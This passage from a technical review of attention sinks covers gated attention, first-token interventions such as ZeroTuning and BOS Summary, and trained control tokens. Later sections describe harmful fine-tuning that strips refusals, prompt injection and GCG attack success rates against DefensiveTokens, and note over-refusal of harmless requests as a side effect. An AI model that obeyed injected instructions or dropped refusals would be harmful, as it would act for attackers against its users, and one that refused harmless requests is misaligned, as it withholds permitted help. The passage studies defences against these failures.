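The best-known explicit gate comes from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues put a gate on the output of each attention head, before the layer combines the heads:

gated output = sigmoid(x·W) ⊙ y

Here y is the head's ordinary output, x is the current token's vector, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. This version has a separate gate for each dimension of the head, while a simpler version has one gate for the whole head.

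The attention weights still sum to 1, but a head with nothing to add can close its gate, so it no longer needs to send its attention to a harmless token. Qiu and colleagues trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on 3.5 trillion tokens and report that neither kind had an attention sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports that, in their work, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8% and training became substantially more stable.

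Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the benefit. Without a gate, a head multiplies the tokens' vectors by a value matrix and then by an output matrix, which together act as a single matrix with limited capacity. A gate between the two makes the operation nonlinear, so the head can compute more. The gates are also close to zero much of the time, so each token receives only part of the head's output. The first reason doesn't involve sinks, so better predictions from gated attention don't prove that sinks were harmful.

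Qiu and colleagues tried gates at five places. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* explains why the head's output is a good choice if the aim is to weaken a sink:

- A gate on the queries or keys changes the scores before the softmax, so it can raise some attention weights while lowering others.
- A gate on the values treats a token's value the same way for every later token that attends to it.
- A gate on each head's output can make a different choice for every token and every head.
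- A gate after the output matrix comes too late to adjust individual heads, because the matrix has already mixed them.

A zero-value sink can only change the length of a head's output, while a separate gate for each dimension can also change its direction. To test whether this matters, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* replaced the separate gates in a trained model of about a billion parameters with their average for each token. The separate gates had greatly weakened a few dominant patterns that many tokens' outputs shared, some of them closely tied to the sink, but the averaged gate barely weakened them. The model had trained with separate gates, though, so a model trained with one gate per head might do better than this test implies.

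### How the designs compare in training

Fu and colleagues trained models with ordinary attention, a sink logit and gated attention at three sizes. Each model saw about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is about 40 billion for the largest. The table gives the average score on ten benchmarks, first with normal training and then with the penalty that balances the heads:

| Parameters | Ordinary attention | Sink logit | Gated attention |
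|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.54 → 40.82 | 40.31 → 41.11 | 40.43 → 41.35 |
| 1 billion | 42.59 → 43.35 | 43.27 → 43.75 | 42.69 → 43.98 |
| 2 billion | 45.46 → 46.83 | 46.35 → 46.50 | 46.30 → 47.70 |

With normal training, both newer designs average higher than ordinary attention at every size, but by less than a point. At 1 billion parameters, the sink logit's lead depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the ordinary model scored 47%, worse than guessing. Without BoolQ, the ordinary model would be slightly ahead.

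Fu and colleagues conclude that gated attention is best at all sizes, but this is true only with the balancing penalty. Without it, the sink logit is ahead at 1 and 2 billion parameters. Ordinary attention with the penalty also beats both newer designs without it, so how a model uses its heads seems to matter at least as much as where it puts its sink.

The models' ability to predict text differed even less. Fu and colleagues measured it in bits per byte, where lower is better. At 2 billion parameters, ordinary attention scored 0.7243, the sink logit 0.7226 and gated attention 0.7232. At 0.6 billion, gated attention scored 0.8176, slightly worse than ordinary attention at 0.8152.

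Fu and colleagues expect the newer designs to help most with long texts. If the first token is a sink, the queries of later tokens must point towards its key, while the other keys must point away from it. They argue that this leaves less room to distinguish relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. Two-dimensional plots of the keys and queries fit the argument, but the ten benchmarks consist of short tasks, so the scores don't test it.

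*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports a somewhat larger benefit from gating. Its two models had the Pythia-410M architecture and were trained on the same 15 billion tokens. The gated model had smaller feed-forward blocks to offset the gate's extra parameters. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 27.99 with the gate and 29.53 without, and the average score on eight tasks was 46.06 with the gate and 44.96 without.

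In the same pair of models, gating lowered the average attention to the first token from 0.084 to 0.013. In a pair with 2.8 billion parameters, it fell from 0.147 to 0.011. Gating also made massive activations much smaller. In the 1-billion-parameter models that Qiu and colleagues released, the largest value in each layer averaged about 11,840 without the gate and 87 with it.

The way training adjusts the first token's value may be part of the explanation. When thousands of later tokens attend to the first token, each contributes to the gradient that training uses to adjust that value. In Pythia-410M, this gradient was about 25 times as large for the first token as for an average token without a gate, and under 6 times as large with one. A nearly closed gate blocks most of the gradient flowing back through it, even if the attention weights stay the same. The paper suggests that this reduces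 the pressure toward massive activations during training. Its measurements show that smaller gradients and smaller activations occur together, but don't prove that one causes the other.

### Inserting an end-of-sequence token

"No attention sink" is an overstatement for at least some gated models. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* tested where the remaining attention goes by replacing one token in a text with an end-of-sequence token, which normally marks the boundary between documents. The table shows how often the inserted token was the strongest sink and the average attention it received from the tokens that could attend to it. The first row, which has no inserted token, describes the ordinary first token.

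| Place of the inserted token | Strongest sink: no gate | Strongest sink: gate | Attention: no gate | Attention: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first token) | 58% | 17% | 0.130 | 0.015 |
| Start of the text | 93% | 71% | 0.200 | 0.037 |
| A quarter of the way in | 88% | 75% | 0.181 | 0.041 |
| Halfway | 91% | 89% | 0.199 | 0.055 |
| Three quarters of the way in | 95% | 99% | 0.237 | 0.086 |

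In both models, the strongest sink is usually at the end-of-sequence token, wherever that token appears. The gate reduces the attention the token receives by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4 but mostly leaves the sink in the same place. The model evidently still learns to treat this token as special, even though the gate gives it another way to switch its heads off.

With the gate, a first token that is just an ordinary word receives less than an eighth as much attention and is seldom the strongest sink. So the claim that gating weakens a sink without moving it holds for the end-of-sequence token, but much less well for an ordinary first token.

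The result agrees with Kiya and colleagues' earlier finding that a BOS token can remain a sink when moved to position 16. Token identity can determine where a sink forms, and a gate doesn't remove that effect. However, an end-of-sequence token also marks a boundary between texts that may be unrelated, so some of the attention it receives may be useful. The test can't separate this from spare attention.

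The remaining sinks may also serve a function that the explicit gate can't. Fu and colleagues point out that a gated model can still form implicit gates if some of its tokens absorb spare attention. An implicit gate would still be useful in a head that has to react to the keys of earlier tokens, like the apostrophe head.

### Changing the formula after training

These designs affect how a model learns, so adding one after training may achieve little. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* tested this by replacing the softmax in a trained 1-billion-parameter model with Softpick, a modified softmax whose weights don't have to sum to 1. With the queries, keys and values unchanged, the average attention to the eight most-attended tokens in each head fell only slightly, from 0.0767 to 0.0754.

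Training with Softpick gave a very different result. In two public models with 340 million parameters, the same measure was 0.0786 with the ordinary softmax and 0.0032 with Softpick. The ordinary model learned keys and queries that give the first token an exceptionally high score, so applying a new formula to those scores still favours that token. The model trained with Softpick gave the first token the highest score for fewer than 1% of queries.

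This test covers only Softpick, and further training might let a finished model adapt to a new design. But its result agrees with what Xiao and colleagues found when they withheld the learned sink token from a model that had trained with it. Gu and colleagues also report that removing a trained sink token or key bias causes a large drop in performance and doesn't create a new sink on the first token. A model learns to use the sink it trains with and needs more training to adapt to a different one.

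### What open models use now

Fu and colleagues say that most open models still use ordinary attention. They sort some of the best-known ones as follows:

| Design | Models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | Llama 2 and 3, Qwen2, Qwen3 |
| Sink logit | gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V4 |
| Gated attention | Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 |

The comparison covers only a few model families, but it clearly shows Qwen moving from ordinary to gated attention. Like OpenAI, DeepSeek has adopted the sink logit, which it uses in DeepSeek-V4. The key bias doesn't appear in the comparison, although it worked as well as a learned sink token in small models. This may be partly because a sink logit is simpler to implement and stores one number per head instead of a vector.

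Both newer designs adjust each head separately without putting a special token in the text, but they don't guarantee that the model can do without the first token. Fu and colleagues recommend counting the attention on both the sink logit and the first token when estimating how far a head in DeepSeek-V4 is switched off. A program that runs such a model with a limited cache should probably still keep the first token, unless tests show that evicting it does no harm.

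## Changing a model's behaviour through its first token

Sink logits and explicit gates take effect during training, but an operator (whoever runs or adapts a model) can also alter the sink of an existing model by changing how much attention it gets or what it contains. If this changes the model's answers, the first token is at least a point of control, meaning a place where the operator's code applies a setting while the token stays the same. It need not be a control token, which carries its own setting and so changes the model's behaviour when added to the text.

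### Multiplying one attention weight

Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, change only how much attention a frozen model gives to its first token. They multiply that token's attention weight a by a factor γ, then divide all the weights by their new total so that they sum to 1 again. The other weights add up to 1 − a, so the new total is

D = γa + (1 − a) = (γ − 1)a + 1

The first token's weight becomes γa/D, and any other weight w becomes w/D.

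Suppose a is 0.6 and γ is 0.5. Then D is 0.7, and the other tokens' total share rises from 0.40 to 0.57. If a is only 0.05, the same γ gives a D of 0.975, and their share rises from 0.95 to 0.974. The same γ therefore has a larger effect when the sink is stronger, raising each other token's weight by 43% in the first case and by less than 3% in the second.

Han and colleagues prove that rescaling the first token's attention weight, a, changes the gap between any two other tokens' weights more when a is larger. Their proof holds the original gap fixed as a varies, but the gap must shrink as a approaches 1 because the other tokens have little attention left. At a = 0.9, halving the first token's weight and renormalising increases every other token's weight by 82%, but their total share rises only from 0.10 to 0.18.

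ZeroTuning also describes a γ above 1 as flattening attention over the other tokens and a γ below 1 as sharpening it. This is misleading, because in its own equations the ratios between those tokens don't change. Dividing by a D of 0.7, for example, turns weights of 0.30 and 0.10 into 0.43 and 0.14, which is still a ratio of three to one. Within a single layer, ZeroTuning changes a in the formula (1 − a)·o + a·v but doesn't change o.

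Multiplying the weight by γ has the same effect as adding the natural logarithm of γ to the first token's score before the softmax, so a γ of 0.5 subtracts 0.69. This shift is constant, but the rest of the score still depends on the current token's query, so the model still computes the gate afresh for every token.

When fast attention software doesn't expose the attention weights, ZeroTuning scales the first token's key or the queries, which multiplies the score. This gives much coarser control. If the score is 6, doubling the key raises it to 12 and multiplies its exponential by about 400, whereas doubling the weight is equivalent to multiplying the exponential by 2. Han and colleagues found similar trends with both methods for moderate factors, but accuracy dropped sharply when they scaled the key too far.

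### Choosing the heads and the factor

Han and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To compare positions, they applied the same factor in every head to one token at a time (the first, second, third, middle or last). Changing the first token gave the largest and most consistent gains on three datasets. The derivation predicts this, because the same factor has little effect on a token with a small attention weight. The comparison shows that the first token is a convenient place to intervene, but not that it does anything beyond drawing a lot of attention.

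The best direction depended on the task. Performance on SST-2, where the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, improved with γ above 1. Performance on BoolQ and LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, improved with γ below 1.

Heads differ too. To profile them, Han and colleagues (ICLR 2026) set γ to 1.5 in one head at a time and recorded whether accuracy rose. Their plots show 32 heads, but the model has 1,024, so each trial probably changed the heads with the same number in all 32 layers. Heads that share a number have no particular connection with each other, so this would be a coarse way to sort them.

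ZeroTuning divides the heads into those that do better with more attention on the first token and those that don't. It picks the larger group and applies the same factor to the top 40% of the heads it has identified. Adjusting both groups together was no better than adjusting only one.

The supervised version chooses the heads and γ by accuracy on 500 labelled examples, which takes four to five minutes on one graphics card. Another version needs no labels and chooses the settings that give the lowest average entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. Across five datasets, average accuracy was 59.00% for the unmodified model, 67.52% for the supervised version and 67.02% for the entropy version. For this comparison, Han and colleagues chose the entropy version's γ using the test questions, without their answers, so that result applies to an operator who has a whole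 batch of questions in advance.

Entropy is unreliable for a single question. On SST-2, a change in γ can concentrate the model's probability on an invalid answer such as "neutral", which lowers the entropy even though the answer is wrong. These errors partly cancel over many questions, so the average entropy is more reliable.

### The gains and the low baselines

ZeroTuning's 15 datasets are seven classification tasks, seven multiple-choice tests and a set of conversations. The classification results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent, include a simpler version that uses one factor for all heads:

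| Dataset | Unmodified | One factor for all heads | Selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, two classes) | 73.20 | 89.60 | 91.60 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five classes) | 45.40 | 49.00 | 52.00 |
| MR (film reviews) | 89.20 | 91.40 | 92.00 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 69.60 | 71.20 | 82.40 |
| CB (whether a hypothesis is true) | 82.14 | 83.93 | 89.29 |
| TREC (type of question) | 14.00 | 21.80 | 26.20 |
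| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 44.60 | 45.20 | 66.60 |
| Average | 59.73 | 64.59 | 71.44 |

ZeroTuning raised the average by 11.71 points with selected heads and by 4.86 with one factor for all heads. The rival method Auto-PASTA, which uses a language model to pick out important words and raises the attention on them, averaged 63.73%. ZeroTuning also raised the classification average by 13.09 points in Qwen-2-7B and by 4.20 in DeepSeek-R1-14B.

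The improvement was much smaller elsewhere. Llama's average on the multiple-choice tests rose from 58.84% to 61.48%. Its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations, rose from 7.804 to 7.966, almost entirely because of better second turns.

Some of the classification baselines are suspiciously low. TREC has six categories, so random guessing would score about 17%, yet the unmodified model scored 14%. On SUBJ it scored 44.6%, where guessing would score 50%. A model this size can probably tell a question about a person from one about a number, so it may have failed to answer in the required form. Without TREC and SUBJ, the average gain is still 9.55 points, but the form of the answer affects scores on other datasets too. Han and colleagues report that both ZeroTuning and worked examples in the prompt reduce invalid answers on SST-2.

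With two such examples, the unmodified model scored 83.4% on BoolQ, slightly more than it scored with ZeroTuning and no examples. Adding ZeroTuning to the two-example prompt raised the score by only 1.6 points, compared with 12.8 without examples. Much of ZeroTuning's gain on BoolQ therefore seems to come from fixing a problem that a better prompt also fixes.

ZeroTuning rarely corrects a model's high-confidence mistakes. On SST-2, it fixed over 80% of the mistakes made with confidence below 0.5, but almost none of the most confident ones. Han and colleagues conclude that ZeroTuning helps a model use knowledge it already contains.

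ZeroTuning conveniently leaves the model's weights unchanged, but its supervised version also needs as much labelled data for each task as light fine-tuning does. On BoolQ, Han and colleagues used the same 500 examples for a short run of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. LoRA reached 81.2%, ZeroTuning 82.4% and the two together 83.6%.

### Higher accuracy is not a chosen behaviour

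In ZeroTuning, the operator searches for the γ that produces the most correct answers and accepts whatever change in the model's processing comes with it. To use γ as a control, the operator would need to know beforehand what a given setting does.

Han and colleagues suggest that a higher γ makes the model weigh the text as a whole, while a lower γ makes it focus on the most important passage. For example, one SST-2 sentence begins "hardly a masterpiece" and then praises the film. The unmodified model classifies it as negative, while the model with a γ of 4 correctly classifies it as positive.

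The tests with fixed factors support this account only in part. Results on all three sentiment datasets improved with a γ of 2 and got worse with 0.6. But results on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, were also better with 2 than with 0.6 (34.4% against 32.6%), while those on TREC were better with 0.6 (17.2% against 12.0%). It isn't obvious why a mathematics problem should need a broader view than a short question that the model only has to classify. The account seems to explain the best direction after the search has found it, but an operator would need to predict it beforehand.

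Extreme values of γ have predictable but not useful effects. The model tends to repeat itself as γ approaches zero, and it stops following complex instructions when γ is very large. So γ clearly affects behaviour, and the first token is a point of control. But the BOS token is identical at every setting of γ, so the token itself can't select the behaviour.

### Giving the first token something to carry

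Unlike ZeroTuning, which changes how much attention the first token (BOS) gets, *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) changes what the token contains. The causal mask normally keeps BOS from holding any information about the prompt, so the method lifts the mask for BOS alone, in a single layer, while the model reads the prompt.

In that layer, BOS attends to every token in the prompt, including the image tokens of a vision-language model. Its attention output becomes a weighted average of the values of all these tokens instead of just its own value. The layer adds this output to BOS's vector, and the layers above compute BOS's keys and values from the result. The cache stores these keys and values, so every answer token can attend to a BOS that contains information about the prompt. The method adds no parameters and does not change how the model generates the answer.

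Zhu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and input type on four benchmarks each. They chose the layer for each model and benchmark using 10% of the questions and tested on the rest. One rival, SinkTrack, also puts information about the input into BOS, but does so at every fifth layer. The three methods that change the sink all used the same step-by-step prompt. Average scores in per cent were:

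| Model and input | Step-by-step prompt alone | ZeroTuning | SinkTrack | BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 72.62 | 73.98 | 73.86 | 74.27 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 77.26 | 74.82 | 74.62 | 78.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B, images | 66.96 | 65.56 | 65.83 | 68.25 |
| Gemma-3-12B, images | 72.69 | 71.49 | 71.23 | 73.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 56.20 | 56.80 | 57.26 | 60.86 |
| Gemma-3-12B, text | 68.03 | 69.34 | 69.19 | 70.78 |

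BOS Summary has the highest average in every row. On images, it beats the prompt alone by only 1.2 to 1.7 points, and the reported standard deviations over three runs are mostly about one point. The improvement across all four models is more convincing than any single gain. The gains on text are larger, at 4.7 points for Llama and 2.8 for Gemma. On QuAC, where the model answers questions in a conversation by quoting a passage, asking for the answer directly worked better than BOS Summary for both models.

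An earlier method, OutRo, also lets sinks attend to the whole input. According to Zhu and colleagues, its developers found that this step alone brought only marginal gains on questions about video and sound, so the benefit may depend on the task. No outside group appears to have repeated the BOS Summary experiments.

### An outside test of ZeroTuning

Zhu and colleagues also independently tested ZeroTuning, but only the simpler version, which uses one factor for all heads and layers. Its average was higher than that of the step-by-step prompt alone in three rows of their results and lower in three. Han and colleagues had reported gains for every model they tested.

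This failure to replicate is hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues chose among five factors, including 1.0, which leaves the model unchanged, so a well-chosen factor should never do much worse than the prompt alone. Yet on M3CoT, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning about an image, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.15% with ZeroTuning and 65.92% without it. Either the calibration questions led to a poor choice of factor or the two set-ups differed in some other way.

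No one seems to have independently tested the full ZeroTuning method, with profiled heads, yet. This matters because selecting heads produced more than half of its classification gain in Llama.

### Why a fuller BOS token might help

Zhu and colleagues tested whether BOS holds information about the prompt. For each of 500 inputs, they tried to match the modified BOS vector to the average vector of the other tokens in the same prompt. At the best layer, they found the right prompt 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% of the time in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance.

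The modified BOS also drew less attention in all five settings tested. The drop was 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B but only 2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Nearly all of the freed attention in Qwen3-VL-8B went to the question and instructions, while most of it in the Gemma models went to the image. A likely reason for the drop is that the new content changes BOS's key, so the key matches later tokens' queries less well.

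BOS Summary may therefore help because the model uses the information in BOS or because it attends more to the rest of the prompt. Llama improved the most although its attention changed the least, which suggests that the information matters for Llama. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Giving a model the BOS keys and values from a different prompt would help separate them, because BOS would still be changed but its information would be wrong.

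If the information does matter, the modified BOS works by supplying content rather than by modulating. The operator decides that BOS may see the prompt, but the prompt determines what BOS then holds, so no one can select a behaviour this way.

Zhu and colleagues also used BOS Summary during LoRA fine-tuning, with three models and two datasets. It beat ordinary fine-tuning in all six combinations, by 0.7 to 3.1 points. Each result comes from a single run, and the largest gain, on LogiQA, amounts to 20 of 651 questions.

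### Using sinks to limit harmful fine-tuning

An operator can also use attention to the sink as a signal during training. When customers upload their own fine-tuning examples, a small share of harmful ones can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with a penalty based on how much each head attends to the sink.

They define the sink as the token that receives the most attention overall, usually the first. For each head, they measure the average attention to the sink on two sets of texts. Both sets contain harmful requests, but one has harmful answers and the other has refusals. The difference is the head's sink divergence:

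d = (attention to the sink with harmful answers) − (attention to the sink with refusals)

About half of the heads had a positive divergence. The number grew when the training data contained more harmful examples, so Liu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of max(0, d) over all heads

The penalty is zero for any head that attends to the sink at least as much with refusals as with harmful answers. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength and is normally 300. After training with the penalty, more than 96% of heads had shifted towards negative divergence.

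The standard test fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. The harmful score is the percentage of malicious requests that the model answers unsafely, as judged by a classifier. Lisa and AsFT are rival defences that limit how far fine-tuning can move a model from its original state.

| Training | Harmful score: BeaverTails | Harmful score: HarmBench | Harmful score: SorryBench | Mathematics accuracy |
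|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.60 | 28.75 | 30.91 | 64.70 |
| Lisa | 14.80 | 20.75 | 22.73 | 69.50 |
| AsFT | 16.10 | 22.50 | 22.50 | 68.20 |
| Surgery | 8.90 | 9.50 | 12.95 | 68.50 |

The harmful training examples came from the same source as the BeaverTails test, so the other two columns are better evidence that the defence generalises. Surgery also had the lowest harmful score in Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, though in Gemma it beat the best rival by only 1.3 points and its mathematics accuracy was 3.3 points lower.

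When the customer's data contained no harmful examples, Surgery's harmful score was 5.5%, compared with 15.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty must therefore do more than stop the model from learning from harmful examples. It probably makes the model refuse more often in general. The harmful score doesn't measure whether the model also refuses harmless requests.

Surgery is sensitive to its settings. Raising λ from 300 to 500 lowered Llama's harmful score slightly but nearly doubled Qwen's, from 11.3% to 22.2%. At ten times the normal learning rate, Llama had a harmful score of 23.3% and a mathematics accuracy of only 6.2% with Surgery, compared with 19.3% and 71.7% with AsFT.

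### Does the sink cause the harm?

Liu and colleagues argue that heads with a positive divergence help the model learn harmful behaviour. Part of their evidence is a correlation. In models trained with Lisa, the number of such heads rose from 553 to 580 as the share of harmful data rose from zero to half. That increase of 27 heads out of 1,024 could easily be a side effect of harmful training.

Disabling heads after training would be a stronger test, but the paper contradicts itself about the result. It reports in one passage that disabling heads with a positive divergence increases harmfulness, and in another that doing so reduces harmfulness, which is the result that supports the argument.

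The off-switch account of sinks also doesn't fit Surgery well, since it implies that a head adds more when it gives the sink less attention. The penalty reduces attention to the sink on harmful answers relative to refusals, so it should make heads relatively more active on harmful answers. Liu and colleagues take the lower attention as a sign that the heads hold on to less harmful information, but they don't explain how that would work. The penalty may help only because it trains the model to process refusals and harmful answers differently. Applying the same penalty to attention on another token would show whether the sink is essential.

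Surgery resembles a control token even less than ZeroTuning does. The company chooses λ before training, and training then changes weights throughout the model. The finished model has no setting at the first token that an operator or user could adjust to make it refuse more or less often.

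## Whether sinks are a precedent for a control token

ZeroTuning and BOS Summary use the first token as a point of control, but the operator's code does the controlling. A more ambitious idea is to let a token hold the setting, and sinks seem to offer a precedent. The argument has three steps:

1. Trained models already use certain positions for work unrelated to meaning, such as absorbing spare attention.
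2. A designer can give this work to a designated token without making the model worse.
3. A designer could therefore also train a designated token to hold a setting that changes how the model processes everything after it.

The argument is a reconstruction, since no one seems to have published it in this form. Zhu and colleagues come closest, describing a growing group of methods that change a frozen model's behaviour through its sink. They sort most of these methods by whether they change how much attention the sink gets or what it carries. Su and colleagues list trained prefix tokens and repurposed sink tokens among four basic uses of sinks. Both papers treat the sink as a useful place to intervene, which is a weaker claim than step 3.

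Step 3 doesn't depend on the precedent, because since at least 2019 researchers have trained tokens that change a model's behaviour. It is still unclear whether those tokens work the way sinks do.

### Control codes and quality markers

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a language model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text. They started each training sequence of 256 or 512 tokens with a control code for the kind of source it came from, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or Legal. Users choose a code when they generate text. Given "A knife", the model writes a scene with a scream and a spider after the Horror code, and a product review with a rating of 4.0 after the Reviews code. Users can add further codes, such as a star rating or an invented web address containing a date.

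CTRL's domain code is always the first token, where sinks usually form. The codes may therefore have been both sinks and control tokens, but no one seems to have measured their attention weights or value vectors.

One token may not be able to do both jobs in every layer. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, massive activations and normalisation make different first tokens almost identical in the higher layers. If that happened to a control code, later tokens would have to pick up the setting in the lower layers and carry it upwards in their own vectors. CTRL has a different design, so this may not apply to it.

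In CTRL, the source of a text determines its code. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) instead used a scoring program to mark each sentence or line of the training text as "good" or "bad", depending on whether its score passed a threshold. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. The model still learns from bad text, but an operator can ask for good text by starting with the "good" marker. In the test for offensive language, 4,096 generated samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary training. Adding the markers only in later fine-tuning reduced toxicity much less.

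The markers worked substantially better when placed before each sentence or line than when placed once per document. The simpler of two possible explanations is that a document mixes good and bad sentences, so a single marker for the whole document is a less accurate label. The other is that a marker at the very start is too weak or too distant.

A single marker can work over a short distance. According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which covers the same experiments, the model couldn't write either marker while generating text for the toxicity test, so one "good" marker at the start controlled samples of up to 128 tokens. For Python code, the model could write a new "good" marker before each line, so it renewed the setting each time.

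### Tokens trained for a frozen model

CTRL's control codes and the quality markers need a model trained with them. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) instead left the model's weights alone and trained only a prefix, a short series of artificial tokens with their own keys and values in every layer. For turning tables into sentences with GPT-2, a prefix with 0.1% as many parameters as the model did about as well as fine-tuning all the weights. For summarising news articles with BART, a larger prefix did slightly worse, scoring 36.05 for overlap with human summaries, compared with 37.25 for fine-tuning. Each prefix is learned from the training data for one task, and an operator changes the task by changing the prefix.

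The best-documented recent case concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that a model reads. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five token embeddings that a developer can place before the whole input, including the BOS token. Half of the training examples contained injected instructions, which the target answers ignored. Training left the model's weights unchanged, so without the tokens the model behaves exactly as before.

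Chen and colleagues measured how often a model followed the injected instruction on 208 tasks. They used fixed attack phrases and GCG, which searches for a string of characters to defeat the particular model and its defence. Quality is the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to GPT-4's.

| Model | Fixed attacks succeed | GCG attacks succeed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 51.4% → 0.5% | 94.7% → 37.5% | 26.5 → 27.0 |
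| Llama3.1-8B | 69.2% → 0.5% | 96.2% → 24.6% | 29.1 → 28.5 |
| Falcon3-7B | 84.6% → 4.8% | 94.2% → 59.4% | 30.7 → 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.3% → 1.0% | 95.7% → 73.6% | 32.7 → 34.2 |

DefensiveTokens meet the practical part of the definition of a control token, since a developer can add or omit them to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way. They work very well against fixed attacks but only partly against GCG. In both Llama models, one token did about as well as five against the fixed attacks. Falcon needed more than one, because a single token reduced the attack success rate only to 70.2%.

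The trained token's position matters a great deal. A single token at the end of Llama3.1-8B's input stopped every fixed attack, but quality fell from 29.1 to 10.7. Chen and colleagues suggest that tokens at the start do better because they can attend to everything after them, but the causal mask only lets later tokens attend to earlier ones. More likely, tokens at the start do better because they can affect how the model processes the request and the document, while tokens at the end can affect only the answer.

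Chen and colleagues report that the tokens' embeddings are about 130 times as large as those of ordinary words, with absolute values that add up to 4,332 on average, compared with 34. They started training from 4,096 random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, whose absolute values already add up to about 3,270, so most of the size comes from the starting point. The large size may still help, because tokens that started from the embedding of a space defended less well or lowered quality more. Chen and colleagues don't report how much attention the tokens receive or how long their value vectors are.

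More recent methods cover several behaviours at once:

- *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trains one token per behaviour and another that means "and", so that users can combine behaviours. Each token goes after the prompt, and training teaches the model to answer as it would if the prompt contained the instruction in words.
- *MOSAIC* (2026) trains fewer than ten tokens for each category of safety rule, which an operator can switch on or off separately. It names interference between categories and refusal of harmless requests as problems to solve.
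- *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) fine-tunes the whole model on three kinds of answer to every prompt, each with its own random string in the system prompt. The server then inserts a string to select the kind of answer, for example a refusal when a filter flags a request.

The random strings are the clearest case of a setting with no ordinary meaning, because their effect depends entirely on what the model learned to do when they appear.

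### What a prefix can do in one layer

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) explains how such tokens can be powerful in some tasks and useless in others. The equation (1 − a)·o + a·v implies that, within a single layer, a prefix can only scale and shift a head's output. It can't reorder attention among the other tokens. If "tomato" attends most to "salad", no prefix can make it attend more to another word than to "salad" in that layer.

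A longer prefix has more values to mix, so it can in principle shift the output in several directions. But Petrov and colleagues found that the attention on each prefix position hardly varied with the input, so the shift stayed in nearly the same direction. They suspect a conflict in training, because the same vector has to produce both a key that attracts attention and a value that shifts the output in the right direction. Li and Liang's original version trains the keys and values themselves, so it shouldn't have this conflict.

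To see what these limits mean for learning, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of digits and then tried to teach them something new:

| New task | Covered by the original training? | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy after changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort in descending order | No, only ascending order | 0% | 85% |
| Do one of four known tasks every time | Yes | 90–98% | High |
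| Sort in ascending order and add 1 | Only as two separate tasks | 93% | – |
| Replace each digit with the number of times it occurs | No | 0% | 92% |

In the descending-order test, the model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and a prefix can't reverse that. In the counting test, the weight changes and the prefix had the same number of trained parameters, so the prefix's size doesn't explain why it failed.

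In the four-task model, the prefix works well as a task selector. Without it, the model has no information about which task to do and picks each about a quarter of the time. Petrov and colleagues think that the attention layer prepares the answers to all four tasks at once, and that the vector a·v then pushes the feed-forward block towards one of them.

DefensiveTokens fit this account fairly well. A chat model can already treat a passage as material rather than as a command, so the tokens may only have to select that behaviour. Chen and colleagues also tried a harder training objective, which penalises the unwanted answer as well as rewarding the right one. With one token, quality fell to 18.7, whereas LoRA, which changes the weights, met the same objective with a quality of 27.5. Training a few vectors was apparently not enough for this objective.

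If a token works by adding a vector, an operator might get the same effect by adding the vector directly, which is called activation steering. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares the two approaches through attention and examines when changes to existing tokens can reproduce the effect of extra prompt tokens. It also stresses that stronger control can make a model worse at the task itself.

### What depth adds

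The limit on reordering attention holds only within one layer, because the shift a·v also changes the queries and keys of the next. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. Let a(i) be the weight that token i gives the prefix in the lower layer, o(i) its output there without the prefix, and M the matrix that combines queries and keys in the upper layer. Apart from a constant factor, the score that token i gives token j in the upper layer is the sum of four terms:

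- a(i)·a(j) × v·M·v
- (1 − a(i))·a(j) × o(i)·M·v
- a(i)·(1 − a(j)) × v·M·o(j)
- (1 − a(i))·(1 − a(j)) × o(i)·M·o(j)

The last term is the original score, scaled down. The term with v·M·o(j) raises the score of any token j whose content matches a fixed direction, so it can change which tokens a head attends to most. Suppose two tokens have the same original score, v·M·o(j) is 4 for the first and 0 for the second, and every token puts half of its attention on the prefix. The first token's score is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1 higher than the second's, so it gets about 2.7 times the weight.

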